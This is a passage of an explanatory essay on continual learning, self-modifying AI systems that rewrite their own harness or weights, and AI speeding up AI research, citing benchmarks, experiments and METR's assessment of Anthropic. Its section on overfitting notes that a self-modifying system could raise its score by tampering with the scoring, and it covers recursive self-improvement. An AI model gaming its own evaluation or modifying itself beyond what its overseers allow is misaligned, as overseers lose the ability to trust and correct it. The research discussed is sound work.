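Other methods limit the damage by changing fewer weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token, and updated only the slots that were unusually active for the new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts cut the model's score on a test of old knowledge by 89%, training a small add-on to the weights cut it by 71%, and updating the memory slots cut it by 11%. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

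Nested Learning, from Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025), changes the design of the network. In a normal transformer, the context changes with every token, but the weights stay fixed after training. Behrouz and colleagues add layers that update at different rates between these two extremes. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand, so a passing detail affects the fast block, while only something that keeps recurring has much effect on the slow one. In a promising but very small-scale result, a model built this way, called Hope, with up to 1.3 billion weights, predicted text better than a transformer of the same size.

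The LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues from recent research that lasting learning through changes to a model's weights may be closer than people assume. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios in January that the company was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild".

Even if one of these methods works at full scale, companies may hesitate to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, more than the computing time. The benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights. An assistant whose weights changed every night would become a slightly different product each time, and somebody would have to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

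### ARC-AGI-3, a game without instructions

The most striking evidence for outside memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player who fails to learn will soon get stuck. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so general knowledge helps little.

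ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 110 of them private. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people finished. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number, but according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one lucky run could then set the standard. The median leaves out everyone who gave up, so matching it takes a bit more than average ability.

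The score for a level compares the baseline h with the AI's number of actions a:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap just above the human level stops a single lucky shortcut from inflating the total. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions in the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

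(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving. It carried that theory into the second level and never recovered.

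### Two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 pictures of the grid, while people take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the model could lose access to the start of a level before reaching the end.

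OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning between actions and one that compacts old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It published scores only for the two settings combined, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

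GPT-6 Astra then went through the private games used for testing commercial models. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, once with only the notes it chose to write and once with its reasoning preserved and compaction turned on:

| Reasoning effort | Score, own notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, own notes only | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
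| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal when the model keeps only notes, presumably because it has to work out the game again at every turn. When its earlier work is preserved, effort hardly matters, and Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from a fuller record of the game.

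Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved. But ARC Prize counts only 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both arrangements, out of up to 480 (80 games at six effort levels). With notes alone, it therefore probably left many games unfinished.

Memory doesn't explain the whole result, because Sol had the same two settings in July and scored 38.3% on easier games. Astra is also much better at using what it remembers. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But at high effort each game cost about $340, while human testers received about $13 per attempt and a $5 bonus for finishing.

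### Is a good enough notebook all it takes?

Some people would conclude from ARC-AGI-3 that continual learning is more or less solved, because a system with fixed weights learned games it had never seen faster than people do. Nathan Lambert had already argued in his newsletter Interconnects that continual learning is a systems problem. He expected better context management to produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by about 2027. The ARC-AGI-3 result fits that prediction well, since changing what the harness kept was enough to raise Astra's score from middling to nearly perfect.

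Storing what a model learns in notes rather than in its weights also has a practical advantage. Laboratories replace their models every few months, and a firm then loses anything it trained into the old weights, but it can move its notes to the new model. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when Tablan and colleagues let it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected.

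But the games were designed so that people could finish one in about 20 minutes, and nothing learned in one game is needed in the next. The memory never has to last until the following week or hold thousands of unrelated things at once. The rules never change, and a correct rule always works. Astra could write down a whole situation in a line or two of its own shorthand only because the games' rules are that short. ARC Prize itself says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

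It is also hard to know how much of the learning took place during the games. Google's Gemini 3 had earlier used the colour code of the first two ARC benchmarks without being told it, which suggests it had trained on many such puzzles. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones so that such training helps less, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of imitations.

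Patel (2025) writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a job involves a hundred small tasks a day that require judgment and "skills & context learned on the job". These tasks differ from person to person and from day to day. Much of this judgment and context, like his video editors' sense of his taste, cannot be written down as rules.

Outside memory may still work despite that, because it can hold examples as well as rules. A model may learn a landlord's temper from fifty of his old emails without anyone describing it. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether this still works at the scale of fifty landlords and three years of emails.

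### Learning across many tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer sequences of related problems that share a hidden structure. For example, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

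The benchmark's strength is its control. Each system also does every problem with its memory wiped, and the gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. It learned to forecast furniture sales and map radio channels, but it learned almost nothing about a poker opponent with a fixed, beatable strategy, even after 120 hands. A common fault was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

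Purpose-built memory mostly did worse than keeping the full history. When Sonnet kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much as the leader. The exception was Mem0, which with GPT-5.4 did as well as the full history, and slightly better in the figures on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*. Keeping the full history works well only while it fits in the model's context window, so these results are less encouraging for a job that lasts years.

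*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tests agents on something closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. One engineering task goes from comparing two versions of a chip design to writing a notice for customers about the chip's bugs. The agents keep their notes and skills from one task to the next, but their weights stay fixed. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks, even with a second attempt after feedback.

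It would be easy to read this as a failure to learn, but the step-by-step figures are less clear:

| Assignment | Ladders reaching it | Ladders passing it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

Opus did not get steadily worse as the ladders went on. Few ladders reached the top because a system that passes about three-quarters of its assignments will seldom pass five in a row. Later assignments are harder, which would hide any learning, but only the easier ladders get that far, which would exaggerate it. To pass an assignment, the work must meet all of about 27 criteria, and the AI grader disagrees with people on about 3% of them. If those errors were random, the grader would get at least one criterion wrong on more than half the assignments.

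The harness made a large difference here too. The same six models averaged 28.2% with one harness and 16.8% with another. *Continual Learning Exam* identifies a missing comparison, a second run in which the agent's memory is reset to its starting state before every task. Without that run, nobody can tell how much of the 47.7% came from experience.

Both benchmarks also leave out the best current models, including Astra, and the gap between Astra and its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 was enormous. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states without qualification that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. That was a fair description of the systems in these tests, but it is a reasonable guess, not a tested result, for Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

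### Six months in the same job

A trial could decide between the two views by giving the same job to four versions of one model and to some newly hired people. The harness would wipe the first version's memory before each task. The second would keep whatever outside memory its developers thought best. For the third, developers would train the day's experience into the weights every night. The fourth would have both the outside memory and the nightly training. All four would get the same feedback and computing budget.

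The job would have to last about six months and include several thousand tasks. Some rules should change partway through, and some facts should come up once in the first month and matter again in the fifth. Much of the work should depend on unwritten preferences that show only in how people react. At the end, the researchers would retest every version on skills unrelated to the job, to see what the nightly training had erased.

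If the version with outside memory kept pulling ahead of the wiped one and improved about as fast as the new staff, fixed weights would be no obstacle to AGI, at least for work of that kind. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the version with nightly training kept improving, LeCun's and Hassabis's doubts about today's memory would look justified. If both levelled off while the new staff kept improving, the problem would be what the model learns from its experience, and better storage wouldn't help.

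## Can an AI system rewrite its own code and weights?

In that six-month trial, developers would decide how each version learns, whereas a self-modifying system makes some of those decisions itself. Several systems already do this, and some have broken themselves.

### Proof before every change

One solution is to allow only changes that the system can prove to be improvements. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program on this principle and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with some ordinary method of doing its work and a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about its environment. Its aim is to maximise utility, the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

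u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value. Part of the program searches for a possible rewrite together with a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

As soon as it finds both, it carries out the rewrite. The new code can replace anything, including the part that searches for proofs.

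The right-hand side covers everything the unchanged machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would bring the letting firm's assistant 10 units of reward, but the unchanged assistant's expected reward would be 12 because it would probably find a provably better rewrite tomorrow. The condition fails, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber shows that, as a result, any rewrite that meets the condition is the best one available, given the machine's axioms and resources.

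The proofs are hard to get. To prove that it should answer complaints about leaks before all others, the assistant would need axioms about how tenants react to waiting, how fast water ruins a ceiling and when the plumber answers the phone. Proving that a change to the software alone would help is hardly easier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of giving a coding agent an extra tool depends on the model's training and the task, even when the benefit looks obvious. In practice, one can find out what a network with billions of weights will do with a new tool only by running it.

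Requiring proof also imposes a mathematical limit. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements. With limited time, it would miss many more. Schmidhuber isn't worried about improvements that have no proof, since people couldn't prove them either. But people usually judge changes to their software by testing them, and seldom prove that the changes are good.

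A system that improves itself by trial and error needs someone or something to judge the results. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify and test its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and weeded out unproductive rules.

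### Testing instead of proof

Zhang and colleagues let a programming benchmark do the judging. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and a deliberately simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite its harness, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each round has five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
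2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If its code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent if it has a high score and few children. In a simple version of this rule, its chance of being chosen would be proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and had four children would get 0.10, while one that solved 30% and had none would get 0.30, so the weaker agent would be three times as likely to be the next parent. Weaker agents get a chance because some features only become useful later. For example, a tool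 that records test results may be useless until a descendant learns to compare them.

After 80 rounds, the system's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system gave itself better editing tools, ways to manage a long context, and a form of peer review for its own work. An experienced engineer might well have added these at the start, so part of the gain reflects how basic the first agent was.

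### Choosing what to edit, and on what evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine had predecessors and has several successors. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, revises a program that improves other programs, based on how good the improved programs are. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edits its own codebase much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but it uses hill-climbing and doesn't deliberately explore weaker branches.

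The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family. It counts the successes s and failures f of the agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number from a distribution whose mean is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Suppose one agent solved six of its ten tasks, but its family solved only 26 of 60. Another solved five of ten, and its family solved 40 of 60. Their draws average 0.44 and 0.66, so the second agent will usually draw higher despite its lower individual score. An agent with no record can draw anything between 0 and 1, so untested agents can also be chosen.

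Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the family records but gave the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed it one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the harness and only one is faulty. If the agent picks a part to edit at random, it has a 25% chance of choosing the faulty one. If a second task fails for the same reason but uses only two of those parts, the chance rises to 50%.

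| System | How it chooses what to edit | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Hill-climbing | 17% to 53% | |
| Darwin | Score and number of children | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Huxley | Record of the whole family | 56.7% | |
| Mendel | Family record, with comparisons between attempts | 78.3% | 50.8% to 93.3% |

The figures for SICA and Huxley, and for Mendel on SWE-bench, come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026). These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the systems used different language models and different sets of tasks. Huxley and Mendel used a set of only 60 tasks, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about six points.

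Mendel's Polyglot result is still remarkable because a freely downloadable model with 35 billion weights outscored GPT-5 after changes to its harness alone.

### Editing the weights directly

None of these systems changes the weights. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes them through ordinary training. In November 2026, researchers reported a more direct method, in which a language model determines new values for the weights and writes them in.

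*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports on the first such experiment, at MIT. GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, edited a weak and very small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited itself.

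One experiment used a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model receives its graded answers to practice maths problems and writes code that reads and changes its weights. It can run itself up to 20 times, to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems or to examine the numbers inside the network as it works. The software blocks the calculations that ordinary training needs.

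The model found that it lost most of its marks on answers it never finished. Nearly all the answers it did finish were right, but many others reached the token limit, and in one it repeated the same sentence 549 times. In an early session, it compared its internal state in 20 finished answers with its state in 20 unfinished ones and took the average difference as a direction, u. It then changed two matrices in one layer:

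W ← W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

This removes 5% of whatever the matrix W writes along that direction. Accuracy on new problems rose slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on reserved problems, and the model decides whether to go ahead. They report the first eight sessions under this arrangement:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy on 490 new problems (original: 57.2%) |
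|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting a lot in 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept none | |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew the edit after the check | |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 slightly in 48 layers | 63.8% |

According to the model's own explanation, the setting in sessions 1 and 8 makes those layers forget earlier tokens faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The gain in session 8 is real, and the edited model needs no extra computation for each answer. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 percentage points and accuracy rose by 6.6, so most of the gain plausibly comes from finishing problems the model could already solve, and it probably didn't learn any new mathematics.

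Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the eight sessions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every session started from the original weights, with no information about earlier edits. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so the three submitted edits could have come in any order, and only one of the six possible orders gives a steady rise. If session 8 had come first, the next submission would have made the model worse. The experiment therefore tested one round of self-modification eight times. No edited model ran the next session, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

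They also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with very large random values, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one and found a ratio of 1,397 in one matrix and at most about 162 in the others. It capped the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. But it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and changing only the damaged one would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

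Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. When working on its own weights, the 2-billion-weight model wrote code that failed nine times in ten, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 tests. In each, the edited version solved no problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

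Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this, since only the largest of the four sizes succeeded under the same conditions, though each size had only one session. The evidence from models editing their own weights is more mixed. At the token limit that all sizes shared, the largest model also withdrew its edit in the end, and it succeeded only after a shorter limit made its tests faster.

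A system could also redesign the training itself. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a network's training run and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture.

### What it costs to check a change

Darzi and colleagues tested agents that rewrite their own harness, using between 8,496 and 9,280 attempts at programming tasks in each run. With their best method, GPT-4o rose from 81.2% to 87.0% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 57.4% to 65.2% on Polyglot. Across all four combinations of model and benchmark, each percentage point gained took roughly 1,200 to 2,000 attempts.

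Small improvements cost the most to confirm. To see a difference δ between two versions at twice its standard error, each version needs about

n = 8p(1 − p) / δ²

independent attempts, where p is the success rate. Near 85%, a gain of two points takes about 2,550 attempts by each version, and a gain of one point takes about 10,200. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still multiplies the cost by four. A system that has already made the large, obvious improvements therefore has to pay more and more to find out whether the next one works.

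Darzi and colleagues trained a simple predictor on 96 edits they had already tested, to identify promising edits before running them. Its rankings correlated only weakly with the real results (0.18 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect), and labelling the 96 edits used 6,144 of the attempts. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the method still beat Huxley's selection rule by 1.9 points, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

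### Overfitting to the test

Selecting the best of many versions makes luck look like progress. If 80 equally good agents each attempt 60 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each, the highest score will be about 65%. A system that kept the top-scoring agent would appear to have gained 15 percentage points without improving.

Researchers usually guard against this by scoring the chosen agent again on tasks that were not used to choose it, as Darzi and colleagues and Fan and colleagues did. Even a separate check can mislead if it uses few problems. In Fan and colleagues' sessions 1 and 8, the edits each gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but on the 490 new problems, with a longer token limit, one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6.

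A harness can also adapt too closely to one kind of task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that automatically evolved harnesses may overfit severely and may do no better than giving the original agent more computation at test time. If that holds widely, some published gains come from a long search for answers to one benchmark.

Self-modifying systems have so far worked because designers keep some parts fixed. Otherwise, a system could raise its score by tampering with the scoring, which is easier than getting better at the task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the rules for picking parents or maintaining the archive. Zhou's system can rewrite the procedure that rewrites its harness, but it can't change the layer above that procedure, the reward signals, or the split between training and test tasks.

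### How far a better harness can go

Zhou's experiments show where changes to the harness stop helping. He used a single model with fixed weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, both to play text-based games and to rewrite its own harness. Its progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, 33.0 in Crafter, 25.0 in TextWorld and 15.0 in MiniHack, but it didn't improve in NetHack, a hard dungeon game. Zhou's explanation is that the model was too weak for NetHack and made so little progress that the feedback couldn't show which changes were better.

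He turned off the model's reasoning during play to separate the effect of the harness from that of extra thinking. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it may exaggerate what a harness would add in normal use, since some of the improvements could be substitutes for reasoning.

A good harness lets a model use abilities it already has. This can have a very large effect, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But once the harness lets the model use all of its ability, further changes to the harness can't help.

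Fan and Huang (2026), in *HELIX*, found signs that the gains from any single harness are limited. They built 65 candidate harnesses for one model and tested them on code repair. The best one solved 4.0% more tasks than Pi, an established harness. Together, the candidates solved up to 58.0% more, counting a task as solved if any candidate solved it. Different harnesses suited different tasks, so a system that could pick the right one in advance could gain a lot. Some of the larger gain is luck, though, because 65 candidates get many more attempts than one.

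Fan and Huang propose to get past the ceiling by alternately training the model on the successes and failures of its various harnesses and giving the updated model a new set of harnesses. Their experiments produced 438 training records for such an update.

### What a system can't certify about itself

Testing can show that a new version of a system usually works, but not that its code will be right on every future input. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) examines when a system can verify this about its own new code.

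A hallway has one light and three switches, and some of the switches may not be connected. Flipping a connected switch always changes the light. An agent flips switches 1 and 2 together, and nothing happens. It then flips 1 and 3 together, followed by 2 and 3 together, and the light changes both times. After these three tests, two explanations remain: either only switch 3 is connected, or only switches 1 and 2 are. The third test added no information, because its result followed from the first two. Flipping switch 1 alone would have shown which explanation was correct.

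With the right three tests, the agent can be certain about every possible combination, but only because it knows in advance that there are three switches and how they behave. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs. The problem arises with just two candidate programs. A search will eventually find an input on which they give different answers if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and no general method can determine that it is safe to stop.

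The theorem concerns certainty about arbitrary code. Lu states that it does not limit practical improvement, and his simulations illustrate why. In one set, a learner could stop consulting its teacher once a statistical check suggested an error rate of at most 2%. When only 1% of the inputs came from outside the familiar range, it passed this check in 91% of trials and never exceeded the 2% limit. A learner that waited for ordinary inputs to make it completely certain stopped in only 5% of trials. An engineer would usually accept a 2% error rate, though perhaps not for a change to the part of the system that evaluates all later changes.

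### When self-modification becomes recursive

If the letting firm's assistant rewrites its filing tool, it has modified itself, even if the new tool is worse. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the change persist, help on tasks other than those used to find it, and make the next improvement easier to find.

| Change | Did it persist? | Did it transfer? | Did it make the next change easier to find? |
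|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's new harness | Yes | To other models, benchmarks and tasks | Probably |
| Mendel's new harness | Yes | To another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% | Partly, because a larger archive allows more comparisons |
| Qwen's edits to its own weights | Yes, but later sessions did not build on them | To new maths problems | No |
| Qwen's repair of its copy | Yes | From text problems to images: 7.3% to 70.2% (undamaged: 84.3%) | Not tested |

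The best evidence of recursion comes from a control in which Zhang and colleagues had the original agent, rather than the improved ones, do all the editing. This version did worse than the full Darwin Gödel Machine, which suggests that the improved agents were also better editors.

Zhang and colleagues had expected this, since editing one's own harness is a programming task and the benchmark measures programming. But self-improvement takes more than programming skill. In the weight-editing sessions, the Qwen model with 4 billion weights had errors in 12% of its code runs, the same share as the 27-billion model in the session that produced the larger model's first successful edit. The larger model succeeded because it changed its approach when its tests went badly, a difference that a coding benchmark might not measure at all.

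Fan and Huang call improvement recursive when the updated model and harness go back into the process that produced them. That seems necessary but not sufficient, because a system could repeat this loop for years without getting any better at finding improvements. Its progress would then depend only on how many attempts it had the resources to make.

A direct test of whether self-modification is recursive would give the first and last agents in a series the same simple harness to improve and the same budget for checking. They need the same starting point because the easy improvements come first, so a late agent may find little left to improve in its own harness even if it is an excellent editor. If the last agent improves the simple harness more than the first did, and the agent it produces improves it more still, the process is recursive. If they all stop at about the same score, self-modification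 has only brought out what the fixed model could already do.

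## Does AI that helps build AI speed up progress?

Rewriting a harness can only make better use of abilities a fixed model already has, but a laboratory can also train a new model. Its researchers propose a change, write the code for it, test it on small models, interpret the results, and put the changes that help into the next large training run. Language models now do part of each step. If the next model proposes better changes, writes better code and runs experiments with fewer mistakes, it can do more of the work on the model after it.

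Nobody disputes that laboratories use AI in this way. The disagreement is about how much AI research automation, the use of AI to do the work of developing AI, speeds up progress as a whole. Take a ten-week research project, with eight weeks of programming and analysis and two weeks of waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks, and the overall speed-up is

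10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6

Even if the programming and analysis took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so it could never go more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has already reached this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also tests every new model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times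 as fast. The size of these gains depends on how slow the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reached that level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That would be a lot of help, but far from enough to replace the researchers.

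Anthropic admits that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, tried to work out what it implies. In his simplest model, researchers originally spent half their time on code, and

output = (amount of code)^½ × (amount of other work)^½

If code rises by a factor of eight and other work doesn't change, output rises by √8, or about 2.8.

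The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move most of their time to the other work, so producing eight times as much code would require writing it about 23 times as fast. The time this frees would raise output to 2.75 times the original. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend 95% of their time on it and need to write it only 4.2 times as fast, which would raise output to 3.07 times the original.

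The quality of the code matters more. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the company's real code output has grown by a factor of 4.4, and its researchers produce only about twice as much as before. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that a supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so counting them as four years of progress would be misleading. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

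Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. They would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

### What the staff think

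In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Under the strict interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The essay considers such indifference very unlikely.

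People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In the early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to a February 2026 METR update, yet they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR believes AI now saves developers time, but METR has had trouble measuring how much. According to Kwa, developers became so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a proper trial, and this reluctance is itself weak evidence that AI is useful.

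The question's wording also makes a large difference. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The same month, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". So the fourfold figure probably overstates the gain, though a twofold gain would still be large.

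### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic's models should also be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside investigation of whether they are. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staffing and AI use.

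METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
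| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in the past year, measured at the earlier period's pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

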